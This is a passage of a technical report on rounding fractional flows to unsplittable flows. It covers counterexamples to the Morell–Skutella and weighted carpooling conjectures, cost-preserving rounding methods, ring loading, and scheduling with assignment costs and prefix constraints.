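At $k=3$ the ratio of the forced change to the largest demand is 1, which the conjecture allows. At $k=4$ the largest demand is 32 and the forced change is 33, so the conjecture fails by one unit. As $k$ grows, the ratio approaches 9/8.

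The network for $k=4$ has 17 terminals and, in this layout, $2^{27}$ (about 134 million) unsplittable flows, whereas Rybin's instance has eight. The case analysis removes the need to check each flow individually.

This network also shows how the upper and lower limits conflict. By our calculation, three of the four gadgets can each serve one central terminal without changing any load by more than 22 units. In the fourth, let $m$ use the left chain and $q$ the right. If $p$ uses the left chain, the flow violates only one limit in the whole network, the lower limit on $b_2 \to b_3$, by one unit. If $p$ uses the right chain, the flow violates only the upper limit on $s \to b_1$, also by one unit. Each one-sided theorem holds here, but no single flow satisfies both bounds.

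The same routing works for every $k$, so $9k-3$ is the exact minimum for these networks. An unsplittable flow can always stay within $\tfrac98 d_{\max}$ on them.

Bérczi and colleagues state that AI models first found this counterexample, which the researchers then simplified and verified. Their paper also uses a separate construction to disprove a special case of the conjecture that concerns assignment problems.

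### Where 9/8 comes from

A short calculation, made for this report, explains the choice of demands. We measure everything in units of $d_{\max}$. Let $\beta$ be the demand of $m$, $g$ the fractional load each chain sends to the hub, and $\delta$ the change we want to force. The two chains carry equal loads.

For an empty $b_2 \to b_3$ to count as a change of $\delta$, its fractional load must be at least $\delta$. We take it to be exactly $\delta$, since a larger load would only weaken the case that overloads $a_1 \to a_2$. The arc $a_1 \to a_2$ then has a fractional load of $\delta + g$, and the arc $s \to b_1$ has a load of $1 + \beta/2 + g$. The two overloads are large enough if

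$$2 + \beta - (\delta + g) \ge \delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad 3 - \left(1 + \tfrac{\beta}{2} + g\right) \ge \delta.$$

A larger $\beta$ helps with the first inequality and hurts with the second. Halving the first and adding it to the second removes $\beta$ and gives

$$\delta \le \tfrac32 - \tfrac34 g.$$

The forced change is therefore largest when the chains send as little as possible to the hub. But there must be more central terminals than gadgets, so $g$ is at least $(k+1)/(2k)$, which is above one half. Substituting this minimum for $g$ gives the theorem's bound, $9/8 - 3/(8k)$. The bound exceeds 1 only if $g < 2/3$, which requires at least four gadgets.

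At the optimum, $\beta$ is $3/4 - 1/(4k)$, which matches the demand of $6k-2$. Symmetric gadgets of this shape cannot force more than 9/8 through these three cases, whatever the demand of $m$. Rybin's graph has the same 9/8 limit, also with a smallest demand close to three quarters of the largest. That limit concerns only cost and upper bounds.

### Why planar networks escape

Even a single gadget cannot be drawn without crossings. We can show this by erasing the vertices that touch only two arcs, as we did for Rybin's graph. Erasing $s$ joins $a_1$ to $b_1$, and erasing $h$ joins $a_2$ to $b_2$. Erasing $p$, $q$ and $m$ joins $a_1$ to $b_3$, $a_3$ to $b_1$ and $a_3$ to $b_3$.

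Together with the four remaining arcs of the chains, these lines connect each of $a_1$, $a_3$ and $b_2$ to each of $a_2$, $b_1$ and $b_3$. The result is the graph $K_{3,3}$, which cannot be drawn in the plane without crossing lines, so neither the gadget nor any network that contains it is planar.

The gadget network cannot have a numbered list of paths like the one used to prove the planar theorem, because the algorithm of Traub and colleagues would then find an unsplittable flow whose load on each arc is at most $d_{\max}$ above or below that of the fractional flow.

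The network is still close to planar. $K_{3,3}$ can be drawn on a torus without crossings so that the source and the hub lie on the same face. Joining four such tori at the shared source and hub gives a crossing-free drawing of the whole $k=4$ network, so its genus is at most 4. A two-sided bound of $d_{\max}$ therefore does not hold for all graphs of genus at most 4, even without costs.

### Is twice the largest demand enough?

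Bérczi and colleagues leave open whether the conjecture holds with $2d_{\max}$ in place of $d_{\max}$. No answer appears to have been published by early December 2026.

Their networks give no reason to expect a negative answer, since a two-sided bound of $\tfrac98 d_{\max}$ is enough on all of them. But no one has proved a two-sided bound with any constant multiple of $d_{\max}$ for acyclic networks in general. Morell and Skutella proved weaker bounds, in which the allowed change grows with the load on the arc. A proof for $2d_{\max}$ would also yield a cost-preserving bound with twice the violation, by the method of Swamy and colleagues.

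The limit on load increases need not equal the limit on decreases. In the gadget networks, routing $p$ on the left chain in the crowded gadget keeps every increase below $d_{\max}$, and only the decrease on $b_2 \to b_3$ is too large. These networks therefore do not rule out a guarantee that loads rise by at most $d_{\max}$ and fall by at most $\tfrac98 d_{\max}$, or one with the two limits exchanged.

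## Turning a guarantee without costs into one with costs

Any rounding method with a two-sided bound can be made cost-preserving if we accept twice the error. Swamy and colleagues proved this in 2025 by generalizing a technique from Linhares and Swamy's *Approximating Min-Cost Chain-Constrained Spanning Trees* (2016). They applied it to the then-open Morell–Skutella conjecture and showed that if the conjecture held, an additive violation of $2d_{\max}$ would always be enough to preserve cost. The conjecture is false, but the method still works with any two-sided bound that has been proved.

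### Rounding a cheaper flow

Suppose a procedure turns any fractional flow on an acyclic network into an unsplittable flow without changing any load by more than $\Delta = \alpha d_{\max}$. The procedure ignores costs. To round a given flow $x$ without raising its cost, the method takes two steps:

1. Find the cheapest fractional flow $x^*$ whose load on every arc is within $\Delta$ of $x(a)$.
2. Delete the arcs that $x^*$ leaves empty, and apply the procedure to $x^*$ on the remaining network.

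Step 1 is a linear program, and step 2 uses the procedure only once. Each step changes a load by at most $\Delta$, so the final loads are within $2\Delta$ of those in $x$.

We can try this on Rybin's instance. It is planar and acyclic, so a procedure with $\alpha = 1$ exists and $\Delta = 15$. By our own calculation, the cheapest flow in step 1 sends all of $t_2$'s demand along its cheap path, plus 19 units in total along the cheap paths of $t_1$ and $t_3$. The arc $u \to v$ then carries 29 units, the most that step 1 allows, and the cost falls from 58 to 22. The costly arc into $t_2$ is empty, so step 2 deletes it. Four unsplittable flows remain:

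| Terminals on cheap paths | Load on $u \to v$ | Change from 29 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t_2$ | 10 | −19 | 60 |
| $t_1$ and $t_2$ | 25 | −4 | 30 |
| $t_2$ and $t_3$ | 25 | −4 | 30 |
| all three | 40 | +11 | 0 |

Only the first costs more than 58. It lowers the load on $u \to v$ by more than 15, so the procedure cannot return it.

### Why the cost cannot rise

The general proof is short. Let $y$ be the unsplittable flow from step 2, and move a small distance from $x^*$ in the direction away from $y$:

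$$x' = x^* + \varepsilon\,(x^* - y).$$

This is still a fractional flow if $\varepsilon$ is small enough. It meets the demands because $x^*$ and $y$ both do. No load is negative, because $y$ uses no arc that $x^*$ leaves empty. The loads in $x'$ may be slightly outside the range allowed in step 1, but only by $\varepsilon\Delta$. Mixing in a little of the original flow brings them back:

$$x'' = \frac{x' + \varepsilon x}{1 + \varepsilon}.$$

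Every load in $x''$ is within $\Delta$ of $x(a)$, so step 1 could have chosen $x''$. It therefore costs at least as much as $x^*$. Writing $c(\cdot)$ for the cost of a flow, we have

$$c(x'') = c(x^*) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\,\bigl(c(x) - c(y)\bigr),$$

so $c(y) \le c(x)$. If rounding had produced a flow more expensive than $x$, moving in the opposite direction would have given step 1 something cheaper than its optimum.

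The proof never uses the sign of the costs, so it also covers negative costs. Therefore, $x$ is a weighted average of unsplittable flows whose loads are within $2\Delta$ of the loads of $x$ on every arc.

Linhares and Swamy had proved their version through linear programming duality, which gives another way to see why the method works. They wanted a low-cost spanning tree, which connects all the points of a network without forming a cycle. The tree also had to respect limits on how many of its edges could leave each of several nested sets of points. An earlier algorithm by Neil Olver and Rico Zenklusen exceeded these limits by at most a factor of 9 but did not control the cost.

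The duality proof assigns a price to each limit that step 1 reaches. In Rybin's instance, only the limit on $u \to v$ has a positive price, which is 2 per unit. Each unit that rounding removes from that arc adds 2 to the cost of 22, which explains the costs of 30 and 60 in the table. A procedure that removes at most 15 units adds at most 30, which is less than the 36 that step 1 saved by allowing more load. In general, loosening the limits by $\Delta$ saves at least as much as a rounding error of $\Delta$ can add.

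### Why the 1999 theorem is not enough

The 1999 Dinitz–Garg–Goemans theorem is not enough for step 2, because it bounds how far loads can rise but allows them to fall by any amount. In the example above, the unsplittable flow that costs 60 raises no load by more than 15 relative to $x^*$. A procedure with only this guarantee could therefore return that flow, raising the cost from 58 to 60.

We could try to adapt step 1 instead. If the procedure can raise a load by at most $p$ and lower it by at most $q$, the proof still works as long as step 1 lets loads fall by $p$ and rise by $q$. After both steps, no load has risen or fallen by more than $p + q$. The 1999 theorem gives $p = d_{\max}$ but no finite $q$, so step 1 would have no upper limit on loads.

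For example, suppose eleven parallel roads connect a depot to a town where eleven customers want 1 tonne each. One road is free and the others charge a toll. The given flow sends 1 tonne along each road. If loads can fall by 1 tonne and rise without limit, step 1 sends all 11 tonnes along the free road, which is 10 tonnes more than in the given flow. With more roads, the excess can be any multiple of $d_{\max}$.

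Morell and Skutella's theorem on lower bounds is not enough either, because it limits how far loads fall but not how far they rise. Showing that each bound can be achieved separately does not help, since a single procedure has to satisfy both at once.

### What remains after the disproof

With the Morell–Skutella conjecture disproved, no one has a procedure with $\alpha = 1$ for general acyclic networks. Swamy and colleagues had concluded from the conjecture that $2d_{\max}$ is always enough to preserve cost. That conclusion has lost its support but could still be true.

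Any larger constant would still be useful. Bérczi and colleagues ask whether a two-sided bound of $2d_{\max}$ always holds. If it does, cost can be preserved with a violation of at most $4d_{\max}$. A two-sided bound of $\tfrac98 d_{\max}$ would reduce this to $\tfrac94 d_{\max}$. If loads rose by at most $d_{\max}$ and fell by at most $\tfrac98 d_{\max}$, the result would be $\tfrac{17}{8}d_{\max}$.

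By our calculation, $\tfrac{17}{8}d_{\max}$ is also the best bound the method can achieve with uniform limits like these that hold for all networks. Both limits must be at least $d_{\max}$, and the gadget networks require at least one of them to be at least $\tfrac98 d_{\max}$, so their sum is at least $\tfrac{17}{8}d_{\max}$. Under the no-bottleneck assumption, the resulting congestion factor would be at least $1 + \tfrac{17}{8} = 3.125$, slightly worse than Skutella's factor of 3.

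The method would help more when capacities are large. If every capacity is at least $10d_{\max}$, a cost-preserving violation of $4d_{\max}$ gives a congestion factor of 1.4, while Skutella's finer rounding gives about 1.58.

Bérczi and colleagues also used the method on a problem about matroid bases, which generalize spanning trees. There too, it turns any bound that ignores cost into a cost-preserving bound with twice the error.

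### Accepting a higher cost for a smaller violation

A planner who can spend more than $c(x)$ can keep the error below $2\Delta$. Swamy and colleagues narrow the range in step 1 from $\Delta$ to $\lambda\Delta$, for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The final loads are then within $(1+\lambda)\Delta$ of the original ones, and the cost is at most $c(x)/\lambda$. This version requires nonnegative costs.

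The proof is almost the same, with $x'' = (\lambda x' + \varepsilon x)/(\lambda + \varepsilon)$. Comparing costs as before gives a slightly stronger result than the stated one:

$$c(y) \le c(x) + \left(\frac1\lambda - 1\right)\bigl(c(x) - c(x^*)\bigr).$$

The increase in cost is therefore at most a fixed multiple of the saving from step 1. The final cost can approach $1/\lambda$ times the original only if step 1 found a flow whose cost was close to zero. In Rybin's instance with $\lambda = 1/2$, step 1 lowers the cost from 58 to 37, so the final cost is at most $58 + 21 = 79$, compared with the bound of 116 from the factor of $1/\lambda$ alone.

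The table below shows the trade-off for planar acyclic networks, where $\alpha = 1$. Its last column gives the largest increase that Rybin's graph can force at the same violation.

| Violation, in multiples of $d_{\max}$ | Cost is at most | Increase forced on Rybin's graph |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 20 times the original | 5.4% |
| 1.1 | 10 times | 1.7% |
| 1.5 | 2 times | none |
| 1.9 | 1.11 times | none |
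| 2 | the original | none |

The last row matches the cost-preserving theorem that Traub and colleagues had already proved for planar networks by a different method. For violations close to $d_{\max}$, the upper and lower bounds on cost are very far apart. At exactly $d_{\max}$, the trade-off gives no upper bound on cost, because $\lambda$ would have to be zero.

### Ring loading

Swamy and colleagues also applied the method to ring loading, where the network is an undirected cycle. Each demand connects two points on the cycle and must travel entirely clockwise or entirely counterclockwise. The problem comes from fibre-optic networks built as rings, which can recover most of their traffic after a link fails.

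Schrijver, Seymour and Winkler showed in 1998 that an additive violation of $\tfrac32 d_{\max}$ is always enough when cost is ignored. Däubel (2019), in *An Improved Upper Bound for the Ring Loading Problem*, lowered this bound to $\tfrac{13}{10}d_{\max}$. Both proofs begin by removing demands that do not cross. If two demands have routes that share no edge, we can shift flow onto those routes until one demand is no longer split. This raises no load, and we can then fix that demand's path and set the demand aside.

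The remaining demands all cross one another, so we can number them $1$ to $m$ in the order in which their first endpoints appear around the ring. Suppose demand $i$ sends $u_i$ units clockwise and $v_i$ counterclockwise. The 1998 proof keeps a running total that starts at $\tfrac12 d_{\max}$. For each demand in turn, it either adds $v_i$ and sends everything clockwise, or subtracts $u_i$ and sends everything counterclockwise. The two results differ by at most $d_{\max}$, so at least one keeps the total between 0 and $d_{\max}$.

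If $p(k)$ is the total after $k$ demands, the load on the edge just after the $k$-th endpoint changes by

$$2p(k) - p(0) - p(m).$$

The largest increase is at most $2d_{\max} - \tfrac12 d_{\max} - 0 = \tfrac32 d_{\max}$, and the same bound holds for the largest decrease. Däubel improved the bound by computing several running totals from different starting points and joining two that come close to each other.

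These proofs are suitable for step 2 because, on a ring, a limit on increases is also a limit on decreases, which is not true of the limit in the 1999 theorem. When all the demands cross, every edge has an opposite edge such that each demand uses exactly one of the two. The loads on the two edges therefore always add up to the total demand, so when one rises, the other falls by the same amount.

Doubling Däubel's bound gives a violation of at most $\tfrac{13}{5}d_{\max}$ without increasing the cost. If the cost may double, the violation is at most $1.95d_{\max}$. Both bounds limit only increases in load relative to the original flow, because the shifts that remove non-crossing demands can lower loads further.

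The best lower bound comes from the problem without costs. Skutella's *A note on the ring loading problem* (2014) gives an instance that forces a violation of $\tfrac{11}{10}d_{\max}$ and conjectures that a violation of this size is always enough. If so, twice that, $\tfrac{11}{5}d_{\max}$, would be enough to preserve cost.

The instance also disproved an older conjecture that $d_{\max}$ is always enough on rings. Researchers had noticed that it closely resembled Goemans' conjecture. Skutella considered whether its failure cast doubt on Goemans' conjecture too, but saw no reason to think so at the time.

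### A weaker condition than a lower limit

The method of Swamy and colleagues requires a range of errors that does not depend on the flow. Many rounding results have errors that grow with the load, such as Skutella's bound of $2x(a) + d_{\max}$. *A Framework for Cost-Preserving Rounding with Applications to Laminar Thin Trees* (Blauth and Zenklusen, 2026) gives a method for bounds that grow with the load.

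They replace the lower limit on each arc's load with a condition on the total reward. Each arc has a nonnegative reward per unit of flow. The rounding procedure takes these rewards as input and must keep at least a fixed share $\theta$ of the fractional flow's total reward. It can empty some arcs if it keeps enough reward on others. As before, it must not use arcs that carry no fractional flow.

The proof again uses prices. Step 1 lets each load grow by a factor of $1/\theta$, and the prices of the limits reached in that step become the rewards for step 2. Rounding loses at most a $1 - \theta$ fraction of the rewards, and loosening the limits has already saved at least that much.

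Blauth and Zenklusen used this to find spanning trees that cost no more than the fractional solution and cross each set in a given family at most 26 times as often as it does. Any two sets in the family must be nested or disjoint. Earlier constant-factor algorithms could not avoid some increase in cost.

Their argument also applies to unsplittable flows, by our own calculation. Suppose a procedure satisfies the 1999 bound of $x(a) + d_{\max}$ and always keeps a share $\theta$ of the rewards. Then there is a cost-preserving unsplittable flow with

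$$y(a) \le \frac{x(a)}{\theta} + d_{\max} \quad\text{on every arc } a.$$

A share of one half would match Skutella's bound. Any larger share $\theta$ would improve that bound and also lower the congestion factor within a budget from 3 to $1 + 1/\theta$.

Rybin's graph limits how large $\theta$ can be. Suppose sending a terminal's whole demand along its cheap path gives a reward of 1. The fractional flow in Rybin's instance has a total reward of $16/15$, but any unsplittable flow within the limits has a total reward of at most 1, so $\theta$ is at most $15/16$. Other numbers on the same graph lower this bound to about 0.854. A $\theta$ of that size would still give a congestion factor of about 2.17.

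The 1999 algorithm does not guarantee any positive share of the reward, because it can remove all the flow from an arc, and that arc may be the only one with a reward. It appears to be an open question whether another procedure can satisfy the 1999 bound and keep more than half of any reward.

### Is any constant multiple enough?

Goemans' conjecture is false with an allowed violation of $d_{\max}$, but a weaker version might hold with $2d_{\max}$, $4d_{\max}$ or some larger constant multiple. Traub and colleagues wrote in 2023 that proving this for any constant would likely be considered a breakthrough, and Swamy and colleagues called the question wide open in October 2025. It still appears to be open in early December 2026. Ge and colleagues' November survey of positive results covers only special demands and networks.

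Disproving the weaker version would require networks that force arbitrarily large multiples of $d_{\max}$. By the method above, such networks would also rule out every constant two-sided bound in the problem without costs. No known network forces more than $\tfrac98 d_{\max}$.

For general networks, the best published cost-preserving bounds appear to be two that Skutella proved in 2002. The simpler one is $2x(a) + d_{\max}$. In both, the excess grows in proportion to the load.

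The same technique can reduce this growth. If we round demands down to sizes spaced by a factor of $2^{1/r}$ and route the terminals in $r$ groups, Skutella's proof gives

$$y(a) \le 2^{1/r}\,x(a) + \frac{d_{\max}}{2\,(1 - 2^{-1/r})}.$$

Skutella's two bounds are the cases $r = 1$ and $r = 2$. More groups reduce the part of the excess that grows with the load but leave more whole demands over on each arc. The best choice depends on the largest fractional load in the network. If that load is $100d_{\max}$, the bounds on the excess are:

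| Number of groups | Largest excess, in multiples of $d_{\max}$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 101 |
| 2 | 43.1 |
| 10 | 14.6 |

When the largest load $X$ is much larger than $d_{\max}$, choosing the best number of groups limits the excess to roughly $\sqrt{2X d_{\max}}$. This bound grows with the square root of $X$, whereas a constant multiple of $d_{\max}$ would not depend on $X$.

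## Scheduling and assignment problems

Goemans' conjecture is true when every path from the source to a terminal passes through exactly one other vertex. Such networks model a scheduling problem in which the middle vertices are machines, the terminals are jobs, and a job's demand is its processing time. Routing a job's demand through a machine means running the job there, so the load on the arc from the source to a machine is that machine's total working time. In an unsplittable flow, each job runs on a single machine. The delivery network with two warehouses and three customers has this form.

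The model requires each job to take the same time on every machine, because the amount of flow stays the same along a path. If processing times depend on the machine, the problem becomes the generalized assignment problem, which is not a flow problem, but the rounding method below works for it too.

### Rounding with buckets

David Shmoys and Éva Tardos published the method in 1993. Suppose a fractional assignment gives machine $i$ a share $x_{ij}$ of job $j$, which would take $d_{ij}$ hours if it ran entirely on that machine. The method has four steps:

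1. For each machine, list the jobs of which it has a share, from longest to shortest.
2. Cut the list into buckets whose shares add up to exactly 1, except that the last bucket may hold less. If a job's share crosses a cut, part of it goes into each bucket.
3. Link each job to every bucket that contains part of it.
4. Find the cheapest way to place each job in one of its linked buckets, with exactly one job in every full bucket and at most one in every other bucket. Run each job on the machine that owns its bucket.

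The shares form a fractional solution to step 4. By a classical theorem on matchings between two groups, any such solution is a weighted average of whole placements, so at least one of these placements costs no more than the fractional assignment.

Because of the list's order, a job placed in any bucket after a machine's first is no longer than any job in the previous bucket. That previous bucket is full, so its fractional load is at least the job's processing time. Summing over the buckets, the machine's jobs outside the first bucket take at most its original fractional load in total. The job in the first bucket adds at most $d_{\max}$, which here is the largest $d_{ij}$.

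The same comparison in reverse limits how far a machine's load can fall. The job in a full bucket takes at least as long as the fractional load of the next bucket, so the machine's load falls by at most the fractional load of its first bucket, which is at most $d_{\max}$. Bérczi and colleagues point out this two-sided bound and note that it also follows from a 2013 theorem of Budish, Che, Kojima and Milgrom on random allocation.

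We can test the method on the numbers from Rybin's counterexample. Suppose three jobs take 15, 10 and 15 hours. Machine A is free, and running any whole job on machine B costs 30. The fractional assignment gives A shares of 1/3, 2/5 and 1/3, so the loads are 14 hours on A and 26 on B, and the cost is 58, as before. The buckets are:

| Bucket | Contents |
|---|---|
| A, first | 1/3 of each job |
| A, second | 1/15 of job 2 |
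| B, first | 2/3 of job 1 and 1/3 of job 3 |
| B, second | 1/3 of job 3 and 3/5 of job 2 |

One of the cheapest placements puts job 1 in machine A's first bucket, job 2 in A's second bucket and job 3 in machine B's first bucket. It costs 30, and machine A works 25 hours, within its limit of 14 + 15 = 29. The same choice on Rybin's network overloads the arc $s \to u$, because the third terminal's demand always crosses that arc. With a single layer of machines, a job adds load only to the machine that runs it.

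### Finishing early within a budget

The makespan of a schedule is the time at which the busiest machine finishes. To keep it low within a budget, we find the smallest $T$ for which some fractional assignment stays within the budget, gives no machine more than $T$ hours of work, and never assigns a job to a machine that would need more than $T$ hours for it. The best schedule within the budget meets these conditions when $T$ equals its makespan, so the smallest $T$ is at most the optimum. Rounding with buckets adds at most $T$ hours to any machine and does not raise the cost, so the rounded schedule's makespan is at most twice the optimum.

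This guarantee does not depend on Goemans' conjecture, because its proof uses only matchings. For single-source unsplittable flow on general networks, Skutella's algorithm approximates the minimum congestion within a factor of 3 while keeping the cost within a given budget.

*Approximation algorithms for identical parallel machine scheduling with assignment costs* (2026) traces the result to a 1992 algorithm of Lin and Vitter, which kept the cost within $1 + \varepsilon$ times its limit and the makespan within $2 + 1/\varepsilon$ times its target. Shmoys and Tardos removed the extra cost and reduced the makespan factor to 2. For machines of a fixed number of types, Nguyen and Rothe (2020) achieved a factor of $1 + \varepsilon$ for both cost and makespan, and asked whether an algorithm could achieve the same makespan factor without exceeding the cost limit.

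In 1990, Lenstra, Shmoys and Tardos had already proved the factor of 2 for the problem without costs. It remains the standard guarantee for machines whose processing times are unrelated, and no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor below 3/2 unless P = NP, as Baba, Bampis and Mitropoulos (2026) note in *Learning-Augmented Approximation for Unrelated-Machines Makespan Scheduling*.

### When the jobs come in order

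Buckets control only the final loads. Suppose ten one-hour jobs arrive one after another, and the fractional assignment splits each equally between two machines. Sending the first five to one machine and the last five to the other gives both machines the right total. But after five jobs, one machine has received 5 hours of work instead of 2.5.

A prefix of the job list consists of its first $t$ jobs, for some $t$. In a prefix-constrained assignment, each machine's load must stay close to its fractional load after every prefix:

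$$\Bigl|\sum_{j \le t} d_{ij}\,y_{ij} - \sum_{j \le t} d_{ij}\,x_{ij}\Bigr| \le C\,d_{\max} \quad\text{for every machine } i \text{ and every } t,$$

where $y_{ij}$ is 1 if job $j$ runs on machine $i$ and 0 otherwise.

If processing times do not depend on the machine, this is again a flow problem. Liu and Reis replace each machine with a chain of vertices, one for each job. Flow enters the chain at the last job's vertex and moves towards the first job's. Each job can receive its demand from its own vertex on any chain, so the arc into the vertex for job $t$ carries the machine's load from the first $t$ jobs. The Morell–Skutella conjecture would have implied a bound with $C = 1$ on these networks.

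Versions of the problem differ in whether processing times depend on the machine and in whether a job may run on a machine that has no share of it in the fractional assignment.

| Claim | Processing times | Machines a job may use | $C$ | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted chairman assignment | same on every machine | any | $1 - \frac{1}{2m-2}$ for $m$ machines | proved in 2025 |
| Weighted carpooling | same on every machine | only those with a share | 1 | disproved in 2026 |
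| Liu and Reis's prefix conjecture | depend on the machine | any | 1 | disproved in 2026 |
| Prefix-constrained assignment | depend on the machine | only those with a share | some constant | open in August 2026 |

The last row is a conjecture of Bansal, Rohwedder and Svensson (2022), whose *Flow Time Scheduling and Prefix Beck-Fiala* connects it to scheduling. The constant in the conjecture is unspecified but must be the same for all instances.

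### Choosing by earliest deadline

The chairman problem is named after a union of states that elects a chairman every year. Each state is entitled to a fraction of each year's chairmanship, and after any number of years, the number of terms it has held should be close to the sum of its fractions. Robert Tijdeman showed in 1973 that no state needs to be more than one term ahead or behind. Meijer lowered the bound to $1 - \frac{1}{2m-2}$ terms for $m$ states in the same year.

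Liu and Reis proved the same bound for jobs of different lengths, in multiples of $d_{\max}$. Their algorithm goes through the jobs in order and applies two rules. A simplified version, which gives a bound of $d_{\max}$, works as follows:

- **Eligibility.** A machine may receive the next job only if its fractional load, including its share of that job, is at least the load already assigned to it.
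- **Deadline.** A machine's deadline is the point in the list at which it would fall $d_{\max}$ behind its fractional load if it received nothing more. Among the eligible machines, the one with the earliest deadline gets the job.

Before the next job is assigned, the total fractional load exceeds the total assigned load by that job's length, so some machine is always eligible. The eligibility rule also ensures that no machine's assigned load exceeds its fractional load by more than one job's length.

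No machine falls more than $d_{\max}$ behind, and the proof is by contradiction. Suppose one has done so after job $t$, and let $s$ be the last job up to that point that went to a machine whose deadline was later than $t$. Call a machine urgent if its deadline was no later than $t$ when $s$ was assigned. No urgent machine was eligible for $s$, or it would have received the job, so each had more assigned load than fractional load. Every job after $s$, up to $t$, went to an urgent machine. Yet after job $t$, no urgent machine is ahead of its fractional load, and one is more than $d_{\max}$ behind. The urgent machines' fractional load must therefore have grown by more than the total length of those jobs, which is impossible.

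The full version requires a machine to be slightly behind before it is eligible and moves the deadlines slightly earlier. This lowers the bound to $1 - \frac{1}{2m-2}$, which is the best possible even for equal jobs. With three machines, for example, the bound is 3/4, and two one-hour jobs are enough to force it:

| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of job 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
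| Share of job 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

If job 1 goes to machine 1 or 2, that machine is immediately 3/4 of an hour ahead. If job 1 goes to machine 3, only job 2 is left for machines 1 and 2, so one of them receives nothing and ends 3/4 of an hour behind.

### The counterexample to weighted carpooling

In a carpool, only someone who travels on a given day can drive. Likewise, in the scheduling version, a job can run only on a machine that has a share of it. The algorithm of Liu and Reis may break this rule. They showed that the rule makes the problem slightly harder even when all jobs have the same length, because under it three machines are enough to force errors arbitrarily close to $d_{\max}$. They left open whether the error can always be kept to at most $d_{\max}$ under the rule when jobs have different lengths.

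Bérczi and colleagues disproved this with a family of instances, one for each whole number $k \ge 4$. Each instance has $k$ identical blocks, each with six jobs and three machines, plus one machine shared by all the blocks. When $k = 4$, there are 24 jobs and 13 machines, and the longest job takes 43 hours. The table gives the fractional loads in one block, in hours.

| Machine | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 | Job 4 | Job 5 | Job 6 |
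|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | | | 27 | | 27 | |
| A | 13 | 15 | 16 | 29 | | |
| B | 30 | | | | | 14 |
| C | | 14 | | 14 | 16 | 29 |
| Length of job | 43 | 29 | 43 | 43 | 43 | 43 |

Every job has exactly two possible machines. The proof shows that some machine must be at least 44 hours ahead or behind after some prefix.

Suppose first that the shared machine never receives both job 3 and job 5 of the same block. It then gets at most 43 hours of work per block, at least 11 fewer than its fractional load of 54. After four blocks, it has received at least 44 hours less than its total fractional load.

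Now suppose that the shared machine does receive both jobs in some block. To keep every error in the block below 44 hours, the other four jobs would have to satisfy the following conditions:

- **Machine A takes exactly one of jobs 1 and 2.** With both, it would have 72 hours of work after job 2 against a fractional load of 28. With neither, it would have none after job 3 against a fractional load of 44.
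- **Machine A takes job 4.** Otherwise C takes it. If A took job 2 earlier, A now has 29 hours against 73. If A took job 1, then C took job 2 and now has 72 hours against 28.
- **Machine A takes job 1, and C takes job 2.** If A took job 2 instead, C would have no work after job 5 against a fractional load of 44.

Only job 6 remains. If it goes to C, B has no jobs and is 44 hours below its fractional load. If it goes to B, C has only the 29 hours of job 2 against a fractional load of 73, so it is also 44 hours short. Assigning both jobs to the shared machine therefore forces an error of 44 hours on either B or C.

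For general $k$, the longest job takes $10k + 3$ hours and the forced error is at least $11k$, so the ratio of the error to the longest job is at least $11k/(10k + 3)$, which approaches 11/10 as $k$ grows. The family starts at $k = 4$ because at $k = 3$ the longest job and the lower bound on the error are both 33.

We calculate that $11k$ is also the exact minimum. Suppose that in each block the shared machine takes job 3, A takes jobs 1 and 4, C takes jobs 2 and 5, and B takes job 6. When $k = 4$, every other machine stays within 30 hours of its fractional load. The shared machine reaches an error of 44 hours only at the end of the last block, one hour more than the conjecture allowed.

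### Muffatti's counterexample

Liu and Reis had also conjectured that $C = 1$ is enough when processing times depend on the machine and any job may run on any machine. According to Bérczi and colleagues, Angus Muffatti disproved this in 2026 with AI's help, in the online write-up *Counterexamples to two weighted-rounding conjectures*. The bound for weighted chairman assignment therefore does not extend to machine-dependent processing times.

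Liu and Reis had suggested that several of their conjectures might combine into one, but the combined statement is also false because it includes weighted carpooling. Their committee conjecture concerns jobs that each need a given number of machines instead of one. Neither counterexample applies directly to it, because it allows any machine to serve on any committee and gives a job the same weight on every machine.

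Neither result disproves the conjecture of Bansal and colleagues, because that conjecture allows a larger constant. It includes weighted carpooling as a special case, so its constant must be at least 11/10.

### The longest time any job spends in the system

The constant matters because of a scheduling problem in which jobs arrive over time and the goal is to minimize the maximum flow time on unrelated machines. A job's flow time is the time from its release to its completion.

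The linear program for this problem looks for a fractional assignment and the smallest possible $T$. For any two jobs $s$ and $t$ in order of release, with release times $r_s \le r_t$, each machine's load from jobs $s$ to $t$ must satisfy

$$\sum_{j=s}^{t} d_{ij}\,x_{ij} \le (r_t - r_s) + T.$$

Any schedule with maximum flow time $T$ meets this condition, because a machine cannot start these jobs before $r_s$ and must finish them by $r_t + T$. The program also gives a job zero share on any machine where it would take longer than $T$, so the rounding must never assign a job to a machine where its share is zero.

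Suppose that rounding adds at most $\alpha d_{\max}$ to a machine's load from any run of consecutive jobs. Each machine then processes its jobs in order of release. Take any job $t$, and let $s$ be the job that began the machine's current busy period. The machine has worked without a break since $r_s$, so it completes job $t$ no later than

$$r_s + (r_t - r_s) + T + \alpha d_{\max} \le r_t + (1 + \alpha)T.$$

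The maximum flow time is therefore at most $1 + \alpha$ times the optimum. Liu and Reis credit this argument to Morell and Skutella.

The load from a run of jobs is the difference between the loads from two prefixes, so a prefix bound of $C$ gives $\alpha \le 2C$ and an approximation factor of $2C + 1$. Weighted carpooling with $C = 1$ would have given a factor of 3 for jobs that take the same time on every machine that can run them. Since $C$ must be at least 11/10, this argument can now give at best a factor of 3.2. Bounding runs directly might do better, but $\alpha$ cannot always be as low as 1, which would give a factor of 2. Liu and Reis found an instance with 100 equal jobs, each split among three machines in shares of 0.01, 0.48 and 0.51, in which every assignment is off by at least 1.32 jobs on some run.

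### Machines that close

Liu and Reis used their theorem to obtain a factor of $3 - \frac{1}{m-1}$ when each of $m$ machines has a closing time and accepts only jobs released by then. Their algorithm respects opening times because it never gives a job to a machine whose fractional load is still zero. It also handles closing times, because reversing the job list turns them into opening times and keeps consecutive jobs consecutive.

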